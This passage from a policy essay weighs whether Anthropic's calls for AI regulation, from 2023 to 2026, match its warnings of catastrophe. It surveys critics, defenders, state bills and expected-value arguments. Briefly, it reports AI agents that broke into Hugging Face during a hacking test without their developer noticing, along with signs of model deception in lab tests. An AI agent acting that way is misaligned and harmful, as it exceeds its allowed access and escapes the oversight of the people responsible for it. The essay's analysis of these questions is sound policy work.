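The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 supports the third premise. It went on for days, and nobody noticed until Hugging Face raised the alarm. A disclosure rule can make a company publish what it knows, but OpenAI didn't know what its agents were doing. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, add that the summer's incidents happened while companies were developing and testing unreleased models. They want the law to cover the development process. Anthropic's 2025 proposal would have required a company to publish its test results only at release, which in these cases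 would have been after the break-ins.

Disclosure can still change how companies behave, for example through hiring. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that when a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He said those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages. Published safety plans would let candidates, customers and journalists compare practices across the industry.

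This probably works best for practices that require little sacrifice. A company that would lose a six-month lead by copying a rival's caution has a strong reason to lose a few recruits instead, and Amodei concedes that commercial pressure toward a race to the bottom is "very real". The third premise is therefore too strong if it means that disclosure does nothing, but it is right if it means only that disclosure can't be relied on to prevent a catastrophe.

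The fourth premise is the easiest to attack, because a person can believe in a danger without knowing what form it will take. Using Anthropic's own voluntary rules as an example, Amodei wrote that a company with a rigid list of safety requirements can easily spend 95 percent of its compliance effort on those that matter very little, and miss some of the biggest risks because nobody listed them. A company can then rewrite its own policy, but Congress can take years to rewrite a law.

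Someone who believes the warnings might also ask only for what lawmakers will pass. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably find the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, so even a unanimous party would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks it would be hard to win that many without weakening the rules until they were of little use.

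He also cites polling in which four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, so a company that asked for strict rules would have found people willing to listen. Anthropic could have supported a disclosure bill and said in the same announcement that the danger called for a power to block models. It went partway by calling its 2025 proposal an interim step, but Amodei did not write plainly that transparency was not enough until June 2026, when he asked for more. The critics have a weak case that Anthropic should have backed a different bill in 2025, but a much stronger one that it should have told lawmakers stronger rules were needed.

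### The alarm that Anthropic said it would sound

Another version of the charge relies on a promise instead of a percentage. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which the company published that March, sets out three scenarios for how hard it might be to make advanced AI safe:

- In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are already largely sufficient, and there is very little chance of a catastrophe from safety failures.
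- In the intermediate scenario, a catastrophe is plausible, but enough focused scientific work can prevent it.
- In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than humans, so nobody should build one.

In the pessimistic scenario, Anthropic's job would be to gather evidence that safety techniques couldn't prevent a catastrophe and to "sound the alarm", so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. In a "near-pessimistic" scenario, it might help halt AI progress while safety research caught up. The company warned that the signs might be sudden and hard to spot, and concluded that it should always act as if it might be in one of these scenarios until it had sufficient evidence that it wasn't.

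Critics argue that Anthropic doesn't have that evidence. Hubinger wrote in September 2026 that the field had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which means making the aims of AI far more capable than humans match what people intend, and that it was "not clearly on track" to have one. The critics conclude that the company should be calling for a halt, or at least explaining what would make it call for one. They complain that it has never published a test for deciding that it is in a bad scenario. Amodei promised in November 2026 that Anthropic "would stop" if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but he didn't describe what would change his mind.

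Amodei came closest to setting a test for when to stop in a July 2025 podcast interview. He said that if developers reached much more powerful models with only the alignment techniques of that time, he would be telling everyone to stop building them. This condition doesn't specify how much more powerful the models must be, or who decides whether the techniques have improved enough. In a separate interview that month, Mann said Anthropic hadn't sounded the alarm because its alignment techniques seemed to be working and it had no evidence yet of being in the pessimistic world. He thought signs of deception in laboratory tests counted against the optimistic world too, which left the one in the middle.

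New Humanist summarizes Anthropic's official line as an instruction to assume that future AI systems are extremely dangerous until proven otherwise. The 2023 text is weaker. Anthropic said it would assume that it *might* be in a bad scenario, and that possibility may justify precautions without requiring a full stop. It linked a halt to actually being in a near-pessimistic scenario, and even then said only that its role "could" involve one. So Anthropic hasn't broken the literal wording of what it wrote.

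The missing test is a more serious problem. In the same document, Anthropic wrote that the worst scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists. In such a world, a company that waits for clear evidence will give its warning after somebody has built the dangerous system. Amodei's September 2026 call to slow down was a warning of a sort, but he issued it in response to faster progress and an attack that happened to do little damage. A threshold set in advance would not have depended on the attack being minor.

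### What the critics would have Anthropic ask for

Some of the harshest critics write on discussion forums popular with AI safety researchers. They distrust Anthropic because they think it drops its promises when they become burdensome, and they cite its abandoned pledge to pause development if safeguards fell short. An Anthropic employee replied to one such post that many of its factual claims were wrong, and that the employee would have quit years ago if those claims were true.

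These critics want Anthropic to again support the mandatory tests and audits that Amodei recommended to the Senate in 2023. They also want it to support penalties for unsafe conduct before any harm has happened, and to state what evidence would lead it to ask for a pause. One forum author would go further, with global rules against building any system that has more than a one-in-a-million chance of taking over and causing extinction or something similarly bad. Nobody can measure the risk that finely, so such a rule would probably amount to a ban on the most advanced systems.

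Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at LawAI, which works on AI law, also distrusts the company, but in remarks quoted by Common Dreams (2026) he called Amodei's November essay very good and agreed with many of its proposals. He complained that the only federal bill Anthropic had promoted was an industry draft that did none of what the essay described. He wants someone to write the strong bill that the essay outlines, and Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports it. If the company put significant resources behind such a bill, he wrote, he would start to view it as "basically a good actor again".

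People who want a pause object to pacing itself. Campaign groups such as PauseAI want governments to agree on an international halt, so that no company has to stop alone. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, doesn't think Anthropic should wait for an agreement. He supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA).

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates the effect of Anthropic's voluntary speed limit. The company has promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research to make future models more capable. If six more generations of Claude come before the point where nobody can stop AI from taking control, the waits add up to 84 days. He thinks six may be a gross overestimate.

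The same calculation gives a more favorable result for the law that Amodei proposes. Six waits of 60 to 90 days total 12 to 18 months, and an agency could lengthen them. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's view in September that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. His proposed law would reach the low end of that range if six generations remain, but would fall well short if only three do. Even these totals assume that progress stops during each wait, although researchers could keep working with the previous model.

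Häggström bases his demand on the moral principle that people on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever their competitors do. Anthropic envisions longer waits, but only under a rule that applies to everyone. Amodei answers that other companies and countries would carry on without Anthropic, and a halt by one developer out of several might gain little time.

Two researchers at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, criticize the part of Amodei's plan that looks strictest, a government power to block unsafe models. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield argued, according to Common Dreams, that regulating models case by case will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. They warned that companies could carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Andrew Yoon, head of research at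 the nonprofit CivAI, thought the proposed waiting periods were too short to stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. If these critics are right, the third premise applies to Anthropic's 2026 requests as well as its earlier ones, since a blocking power would also fail to prevent the catastrophe.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, has studied the dangers of advanced AI since the 2000s. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky dispenses with percentages like Amodei's, as New Humanist notes, and claims that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Researchers at the institute have drafted an international agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power developers may use to train a model, restrict research that makes AI more dangerous, and track AI chips to catch cheating. People could keep using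 today's AI applications.

To satisfy the institute, Anthropic would have to ask Washington to negotiate a treaty that ended Anthropic's own frontier research. Amodei rejects a halt partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. The draft relies on chip tracking, which is meant to address that fear. The disagreement is largely about whether inspectors could detect a secret training program in time.

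Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations were in place. The sponsors want Anthropic to support the bill. That is a lot to ask of Amodei, because the powerful AI he expects to build would probably be illegal under it. The bill would bind only the United States, and it would still face the president's veto.

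### The stock-market listing

Many critics attribute the gap between Anthropic's warnings and its requests to money. The company's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after a share sale and private placement that raised more than $107 billion and valued it at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) carried a Reuters calculation that the seven co-founders' stakes were worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) put Amodei's fortune at $19.8 billion. A law that let an agency hold back the next Claude model would threaten that wealth. The software researcher Andy Matuschak had already complained that the 2023 document on Anthropic's core views never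 discusses the incentives of its founders, funders and employees, all of whom stand to gain from going faster. But if money alone explained the requests, they should have weakened as the listing approached, and in public they became stricter. Amodei published his five principles eleven days after the shares began trading. Investors don't seem to have expected the principles to cost them much. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that the shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, perhaps because investors doubted that Congress would pass the rules, or because rules that bind every developer would do little to reduce Anthropic's lead.

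## The case that the requests are realistic and strategic

Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25 percent can still sensibly ask Congress for a modest law. The 25 percent is an estimate of the danger, but the choice between two requests depends on how much each would reduce it, and a demand that Congress ignores may not reduce it at all. Anthropic's defenders think the critics skip this comparison when they infer from a grave warning that the speaker should want the strictest rules.

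The defenders still have to show that the company's mild requests of 2024 and 2025 did more good than strict ones would have. They argue that a strict early law would have aimed at the wrong things, and that disclosure would produce the evidence for a better one. They add that modest bills are easier to pass than ambitious ones, and that an AI company loses influence if it asks for laws that cannot pass.

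### Laws written too early

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei based the case against early rules partly on the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among so many people that no central authority can gather it all. An official writing safety rules for AI models in 2023 would have had to know which tests reveal a dangerous ability, which safeguards work and what each one costs. Even the companies building the models didn't know most of this.

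Amodei also invoked the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can change its course easily, but they can't foresee its effects. By the time the effects are plain, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

A detailed law passed early could have missed later risks. Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony focused mostly on biological weapons. If Congress had responded with a detailed list of biological questions that every model must refuse to answer, companies would have spent years perfecting those refusals. The list would have done nothing about the agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills.

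In his January essay, Amodei called this kind of outcome "safety theater". He wrote that Anthropic can choose to pay heavily to reduce a risk it finds credible, but a law also makes companies that doubt the risk pay, and he acknowledged that they might be right. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, quoted the passage in his notes on the essay and called the position extremely pragmatic.

The Collingridge dilemma only partly supports waiting, because the danger of acting too late is half of the dilemma. That danger is a serious concern for someone who expects powerful AI within two years. Collingridge himself advised preferring decisions that people can easily correct, and a law can follow that advice by requiring tests and letting an agency revise those tests.

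Anthropic asked for this kind of flexibility when it endorsed SB 53, California's transparency bill. It noted that the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations might miss some powerful models, and it asked that regulators have the power to update the rules (Anthropic 2025). The same power could keep a testing law current. Hayek's point is therefore a strong objection to detailed rules fixed in a statute, but a much weaker one to strict rules that an agency can revise.

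### Disclosure as a source of evidence

Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push* reported that Amodei, in his June 2025 New York Times essay, asked for a federal transparency standard "so that emerging risks are made clear to the American people". Lawmakers could then track the models' abilities and decide whether to require more.

SB 53 shows how this might work. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and to publish a summary of their risk assessments before they deploy a powerful new model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and give it confidential summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. The law also protects employees who reveal violations. Over time, lawmakers could see which dangers occur at several companies and which safeguards fail, and write a stricter law to address them.

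Jack Clark made a similar case in a talk in October 2025. He called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. He wanted AI companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's concerns. This remedy sounds mild next to his description of AI, but it follows from his view that people can't tame the creature until they have acknowledged that it is real and begun to understand it.

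This plan's weakness is that it needs two laws, and the second has to pass in time. Suppose two dangers are equally likely to be the real one, and lawmakers can't tell which is. A law against the real one would cut the risk of catastrophe by 3 percentage points, and a law against the other would do nothing. If Congress guesses now, it cuts the risk by 1.5 points on average. If it waits for disclosure to reveal the real danger, it cuts the risk by 3 points, but only if it then passes the law before the catastrophe. Waiting is better only if the chance of passing the law in time is above 50 percent.

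Amodei wrote in June 2025 that AI could change the world fundamentally within two years, and a year later that Congress can take several years to act. If he is right about both, it's hard to put the plan's chance of getting a second law in time above 50 percent. The chance looks better if a state can pass that law, since Illinois lawmakers passed one stricter than SB 53 less than a year after California adopted it.

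Compulsory disclosure also produced little of the evidence that changed Amodei's mind. Anthropic discovered Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability in its own tests and announced it voluntarily, and the attack on Hugging Face came to light because Hugging Face noticed it. Both events support the broader claim that policy changes when people see concrete evidence.

### Bills that can pass

In January 2026, Amodei wrote that during 2023 and 2024 some of the loudest people worried about AI had used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. He blamed them for the hostile politics that followed. He thought a backlash was inevitable and would make the subject partisan and gridlocked. He argued that the most constructive course was to "advocate for limited rules while we learn" whether there was evidence for stronger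 ones.

The political climate in 2025 was hostile. Anthropic was the only major AI company to back SB 53 openly, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy*, and Amodei described his support as a practical move while federal legislation stalled. Although the law spared companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of hurting startups and seeking "regulatory capture", which means bending the rules to suit itself. Clark found the accusation "perplexing". The episode suggests that a stricter bill would have faced fierce opposition in Washington, but also that moderate requests didn't earn the company much goodwill there.

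By August 2026 Amodei thought the approach was working. In an exchange on X with the investor Gavin Baker, he denied that his preferred regulatory path had failed. Six months earlier, he wrote, most of the industry was still pushing to override all state regulation, with no apparent federal replacement. Now the Trump administration was reportedly planning to test frontier models before deployment, and he was "very supportive".

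Illinois is the best example of modest laws leading to stronger ones. In May 2026 its House unanimously passed SB 315, which combined the transparency duties of the California and New York laws with third-party audits of whether companies follow their own safety policies. Shakeel Hashim, a journalist who covers AI policy, wrote in Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* that the bill wasn't especially burdensome but was meaningfully stronger than anything before it. He expected each such law to raise the standard a federal deal would have to meet. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a group that backed all three state laws, told him that safety advocates "have a stronger hand to play when stronger laws are on the books".

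After Amodei admitted in June 2026 that the earlier measures were "not enough," he could no longer defend disclosure as an adequate response to the danger. His defense then depended on the claim that nothing better was available, partly because nobody knew how to design it and partly because few policymakers wanted it. That claim can be tested against the record of actual bills, starting with the failure of SB 1047 in 2024 and the passage of the milder SB 53 a year later.

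Anthropic's policy staff make the argument too. After a draft federal bill that the company had shared with a few congressional offices leaked in October 2026, Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, responded that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic would ultimately like to see in law. He wrote that some members of Congress had deep reservations about any bill that didn't limit regulation at either the state or the federal level, and that a company hoping to advance the discussion had to address their concerns. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that circulating a bill means asking for what is in it. Other parties will bargain down from it, so a company that starts with the compromise may end up with less.

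### A place at the frontier

Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy of leading the industry by example a "race to the top". Once rivals adopt the same safety practices, lawmakers can make them legal duties without requiring anything untried. Anthropic made this argument for SB 53, pointing out that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had all adopted safety policies similar to its own.

If the strategy works, it gives Anthropic a reason to avoid extreme requests. A company that demanded a halt while selling its models might seem insincere to senators and hostile to the rest of the industry, and neither group would listen to its next proposal. Amodei has worked to keep policymakers in Washington willing to listen. In October 2025 he publicly supported Trump's AI Action Plan and stressed the company's $200 million contract with the Department of Defense.

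In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach doubts that Anthropic's influence on rivals is as strong as it looks. He notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have arrived at similar safety policies independently, because they faced similar regulatory pressure. He also thinks rivals have less reason to copy Anthropic as it becomes a serious competitor for their revenue and contracts.

There is also some evidence that policymakers will listen to people who make strict demands. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell asked for licensing at the same 2023 Senate hearing where Amodei asked for mandatory tests, and its chair was already talking about a licensing regime. They were scientists without a product to sell, so a company might get a worse reception. Nobody knows, because no frontier developer has lobbied Congress to shut down its own industry. The argument that moderate requests preserve influence is the hardest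 of the defenders' arguments to check, since a company can use it to excuse almost any compromise.

### Outside support, and who has ties

California Governor Gavin Newsom assembled a working group of academics and industry experts, which endorsed a "trust but verify" approach to AI in 2025. Anthropic sees SB 53 as applying that principle. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the group's three leaders, commented on a draft of Amodei's June 2026 essay, but he did so a year after the group had reported.

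Wisor's Secure AI Project has a similar connection, because its co-founder Nick Beckstead also commented on the draft. Fortune reported that Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to Public First Action, a political group that campaigns for AI safety rules. The group's praise for Anthropic's proposals is therefore weak evidence that outsiders find them reasonable.

Other ties come from shared funders. The forum post *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* names Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried as early investors in Anthropic. All three were among the largest funders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and that helped build the field of AI safety. Their money has supported many safety groups, including some of Anthropic's critics.

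Charlie Bullock of LawAI is a more useful source because he both credits and criticizes the company. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes him calling the leaked draft "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill". He also said that it was weaker in some key ways than the leading House bill, and that new bills should ideally go further than the House bill because political momentum had shifted toward safety. So he thought the proposal was sensible, but did not agree that a modest request was the best strategy by then.

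### Comparing two requests

The defenders' reply to the critics comes down to a multiplication:

Expected cut in risk = chance that the request becomes law × cut in risk if it does

With invented numbers, a modest law and a strict one might compare like this:

| Request | Chance of passing | Cut in risk if it passes | Expected cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modest law | 60 percent | 0.5 percentage points | 0.30 points |
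| Strict law | 5 percent | 3 percentage points | 0.15 points |

The strict law would do six times as much good as the modest one, but the modest law is the better request because it is twelve times as likely to pass. The strict law would be the better request if its chance of passing exceeded 10 percent, because 10 percent of its 3-point benefit is 0.30 points, the same as the modest law's expected benefit.

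The overall probability of catastrophe doesn't appear in the formula. If it were twice as high and each law still removed the same share of it, both expected cuts would double, and the modest law's would still be larger. So a warning of 25 percent doesn't by itself commit anyone to the strictest request.

The overall probability does matter when someone objects to a law's cost. If the catastrophe is human extinction, cutting its probability by 0.30 percentage points would save 24 million lives in expectation, and no plausible compliance cost for a few AI companies compares with that. Someone who believes such a warning can object that a strict law wouldn't work or wouldn't pass, but can't give much weight to the companies' costs. Anthropic's insistence in 2024 on keeping compliance costs small makes sense mainly as a way to win votes.

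The table also treats the two requests as alternatives, although a strict request often ends in a compromise. Suppose Anthropic asked for the strict law and, whenever it failed, Congress passed the modest one 60 percent of the time. The expected cut would be 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.5, or about 0.44 points, compared with 0.30 from asking only for the modest law. Asking for the strict law would be a mistake only if it lowered the modest law's chance from 60 percent to below about 32 percent. The defense therefore depends on a large backlash, and Amodei claims in his account of 2023 and 2024 that there was one.

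A bold request can also change which policies people consider acceptable, a range called the Overton window. A proposal with a 5 percent chance this year may have a 20 percent chance in two years because respected people kept making it, and the formula doesn't include that increase.

However, a weak law can block a stronger one. Suppose that without a federal law there is a 20 percent chance of state laws that cut the risk by 2 points, an expected cut of 0.4 points. If the modest federal law overrides them, it cuts the risk by 0.5 points, a net gain of 0.1. Because the federal law has a 60 percent chance of passing, requesting it reduces the expected risk by only 0.06 points. If the chance of strong state laws were 30 percent, the expected risk would be higher with the federal law than without it.

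This danger was real in 2025 and 2026. As CryptoSlate described it, Amodei's June 2025 proposal would have let states pass narrow disclosure rules that a later federal standard would override. By May 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte was offering mandatory transparency in exchange for a moratorium on state AI laws. Modest state laws helped build toward SB 315, but a modest federal law on those terms would have stopped that progress.

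### Amodei's reply of October 2026

Amodei gave his fullest public answer to critics in a long post on X on 21 October 2026. The post had more than 800,000 views by that afternoon, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). He was replying to Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, who thought Anthropic still wasn't engaging with the central criticism of its leaked bill. The text of the post is on SuperX, a site that profiles X accounts.

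In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz sets out nine things that Calvin said made him doubt the company. Some concerned the race, such as deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Others concerned softened commitments, including the pledge to pause that Anthropic dropped from its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026, and the last was the draft bill.

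Amodei answered with nine decisions from the past year that he said had been costly to Anthropic and good for safety. The company had Mythos-class models in February but didn't make them generally available until June, and he thought this had probably used up much of a several-month lead. Its filters against biological misuse were so strict that biologists joked about them and competitors advertised their own laxer ones. It refused to sell to companies under Chinese control, and it had just put 5 percent of the company into a public benefit fund. He also cited its support for state safety laws and export controls, its public reporting on risks, and his June essay.

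These decisions are good evidence against the charge that Amodei doesn't believe his own warnings. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic, accepts that they came at substantial cost, though he thinks other considerations forced several of them. The decisions are much weaker evidence on whether Anthropic asked governments for enough, because a company can give up revenue for safety and still lobby for a law that is too weak.

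Amodei's claim about SB 53 is more directly relevant to the requests. He wrote that Anthropic had argued for a stronger bill than the one California passed and was "not the limiting factor" in its strength. If so, critics can't blame the company for how mild the law is. But in September 2025, the improvements Anthropic publicly asked for were wider coverage, more detail about companies' tests and safeguards, and a power to update the rules. It also praised the bill for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. Anthropic may have sought more in private, but the stronger version it described in public was still a disclosure law.

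His claim about the June essay is evidence against the idea that only modest requests are worth making. He wrote that in June a government power to block models was outside the Overton window, or perhaps on its edge, that opponents attacked Anthropic intensely for proposing it, and that the window had since moved. So he had asked for something he thought politicians might not accept, and within four months it was much closer to the mainstream. The attack on Hugging Face probably did more to change opinion than the essay did, but because he had asked early, a worked-out proposal was available when opinion changed.

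Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled three of Calvin's items better: the draft bill, a letter to Congress about its models' break-ins, and a remark that "you can't do safety from second place". He blamed careless writing and changes that were slow to reach every team in a company of more than 5,000 people, and he took responsibility as chief executive. He defended the new Responsible Scaling Policy by repeating his June complaint about rigid lists of safety requirements. Some people object that a private company shouldn't decide who gets access to powerful models. Amodei answered that he would prefer the government to decide, and that this is why Anthropic asks for regulation.

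He also conceded that several of his nine decisions reduce the danger of people misusing AI but do less to prevent loss of control, so someone who cares far more about loss of control might judge the record differently. Mowshowitz similarly thinks that Anthropic looks very good if the kind of careful work it does can solve the problem, but that things look grim for everyone if the problem is much harder.

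## The case that the warnings, not the requests, are out of line

The critics and defenders of Anthropic's requests mostly agree that AI could soon cause a catastrophe. Others think the danger is smaller or further off than Amodei claims. On this view, modest rules were about right in 2024 and 2025, and the blocking power and speed limit he asked for in 2026 go too far.

A separate charge is that Anthropic's leaders would have asked for more if they fully believed their warnings. Either charge can be true without the other. In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, the blogger Sean Goedecke finds the idea of AI wiping out humanity too silly to believe, but he does not doubt that the people who warn about it are sincere.

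### A danger smaller or further off

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for slower AI development, President Trump told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in a live phone call that the warnings were "a hoax" and that robots were not going to take over the world. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) also reports that in June the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could get around their cybersecurity guardrails. So the White House takes at least one of Amodei's warnings seriously, and it disagrees with him mostly about the loss of human control.

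David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, is more careful. In a May 2025 podcast quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he called mass unemployment and a superintelligence beyond human control "legitimate things to worry about", but thought people were hyping them to a level for which there was "simply no evidence". That was easier to defend then than it is now, because Claude Mythos Preview and the break-in at Hugging Face have since provided evidence about cyberattacks, though neither did the kind of damage Amodei fears.

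Sacks thinks Amodei's 2026 requests would do harm. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports that Sacks predicts models would wait in long queues for testing and approval, as American drivers do at the Department of Motor Vehicles, while China adopted no such constraints. Kahn replies that San Francisco has strict food safety rules and more than 3,000 restaurants. This shows that a regulated industry can thrive, but it doesn't address Sacks's concern about competition with China. A better reply is that Anthropic's June framework would let a company release a model without waiting for approval. Sacks's objection applies more strongly to the November outline, which includes waits of 60 to 90 days.

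Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, makes the legal case for modest rules in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (2026). He praises Amodei's January essay for its restraint and doesn't accuse him of exaggerating. He wants governments to step in only for "proven, empirical risks at the frontier", with sunset clauses so that laws expire unless lawmakers renew them. But he complains that Amodei's distinction between powerful AI and what Frazier calls "Boring AI" fades as the essay goes on, so people who see only excerpts may come to fear ordinary software. By Frazier's standard, a rule about agents that hack outside companies now looks justified, but a rule against human extinction doesn't. The standard works for dangers that first appear as small accidents, but it fails if the first clear proof of a danger is the catastrophe itself.

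Conservative columnists prefer to attack Amodei's record. TheBlaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) goes back to 2019, when he was research director at OpenAI and the company withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model. GPT-2 caused no catastrophe, but the risks OpenAI cited were fake news, impersonation and spam. Townhall's *Panic-Induced AI Regulations Are Backfiring* (2026) has a better example. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would write 90 percent of computer code within months, and later that year the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the share nearer 50 percent. By May 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company merged. This is one company's count of its own work, but it makes the forecast look early rather than foolish.

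The skeptics' best example may be Amodei's 2023 warning to the Senate of a "substantial risk" that AI would supply the missing steps for biological weapons within two to three years. In June 2026, near the end of that period, he was still writing that biological risks might soon follow the cyber ones. A warning of risk isn't a failed prediction just because the risk doesn't materialize, but the dates of a forecaster who tends to be early deserve somewhat less weight.

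The warnings are also weak on how AI would kill everyone. When pressed, Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, mentioned a synthesized virus or a hacking spree against critical infrastructure. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* treats such events as crises that could kill people without ending civilization, and recommends "anxiety and regulation—not bunkers". This view is closer to Amodei's than it sounds, because he gave a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", and an engineered plague that killed millions would surely count. Anyone who agrees with GZERO Media can reject the warnings of extinction and still want more than a disclosure law.

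Some researchers doubt that today's methods can produce the system Amodei describes. The computer scientist Cal Newport claims in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI can't build superintelligent AI. A day earlier, he had argued that agents built on language models can't become superintelligent on their own because their abilities are too uneven and limited. The Hindustan Times column *Will the AI frenzy add up to anything?* adds that only part of what people know can be learned from text. OpenAI's Astra model drew one user a schematic of a jet engine, but somebody would still have to build, equip and staff a factory to make the engine, and the columnist expects the model to need repeated human help along the way. This is a good reason to expect slow change in manufacturing, but a weaker reason to expect it in hacking or AI research,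 where nearly all the work happens on a computer.

The Hindustan Times columnist also lists the supply of power and chips as obstacles to superintelligence, and predicts that companies will deploy agents slowly until someone finds a way to give AI the kind of inhibitions that shame and disgust give people. That is much slower than Amodei forecast in June, when he thought powerful AI was likely within a year or two if the scaling laws held. Both could be partly right, since an AI could become a very dangerous hacker long before it could excel at a job like divorce law.

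If powerful AI is decades away, governments have time to learn from disclosure before they write stricter rules, and Anthropic's 2025 requests were right on the merits. To conclude that the 2026 requests go too far, a skeptic must be confident that powerful AI is that far off, or believe, as Sacks does, that strict rules would themselves be dangerous.

### From modest requests to weak belief

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the best-known attempt to infer Amodei's beliefs from his behavior, though he was talking about Amodei's work, not his lobbying. According to The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split*, he wrote that Amodei was a doomer who kept working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that is better than most humans at most tasks. LeCun's two possible explanations were that Amodei was intellectually dishonest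 or morally corrupt, or that he had a "huge superiority complex" and thought only he was enlightened enough to have access to AI. Of these, only dishonesty implies that Amodei doesn't believe his warnings, since someone who trusts nobody else with AI may sincerely fear it.

Sacks applied the same reasoning to Amodei's call for a slowdown. In September 2026 he wrote that if Anthropic's unreleased models were that scary, the company should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". David McGarry (2026), in *AI Geniuses Are Decidedly Not Policy And Economic Geniuses*, objects that Amodei warns of catastrophe but won't accept full limits until they bind the whole industry. *Artificial Guarantees*, by ControlAI, a campaign group that takes the danger seriously, compares Amodei's warning of large-scale destruction within one to three years with Anthropic's lobbying over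 California's safety rules. It concludes only that the company's words and deeds don't match.

Applied to the requests, the argument goes like this. People who expect a disaster ask for rules strong enough to prevent it. Anthropic's leaders asked for disclosure, so they don't expect a disaster, or not as strongly as they claim. How much this proves depends on how often a sincere believer would ask for little anyway:

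P(belief, given modest requests) = P(modest requests, given belief) × P(belief) ÷ P(modest requests)

Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that Amodei believes his warnings, and that a nonbeliever would make modest requests 90 percent of the time. (All the numbers here are invented.) If a believer would make them only 10 percent of the time, Anthropic's modest requests should lower the observer's estimate to 10 percent. If a believer would make them 60 percent of the time, for the sort of reasons Anthropic's defenders give, the estimate should fall only to 40 percent.

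Anyone who takes modest requests as evidence that Amodei doesn't believe his warnings has to take the stricter requests of 2026 as evidence that he does. If a believer would ask for a blocking power 60 percent of the time and a nonbeliever 20 percent, the same observer's confidence that he believes them should go from 40 percent back up to 67. Trump instead took the call for regulation as a sign of a hoax, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". If modest and strict requests both show that Amodei doesn't believe his warnings, then his requests are no evidence about his beliefs.

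### Other reasons to ask for little

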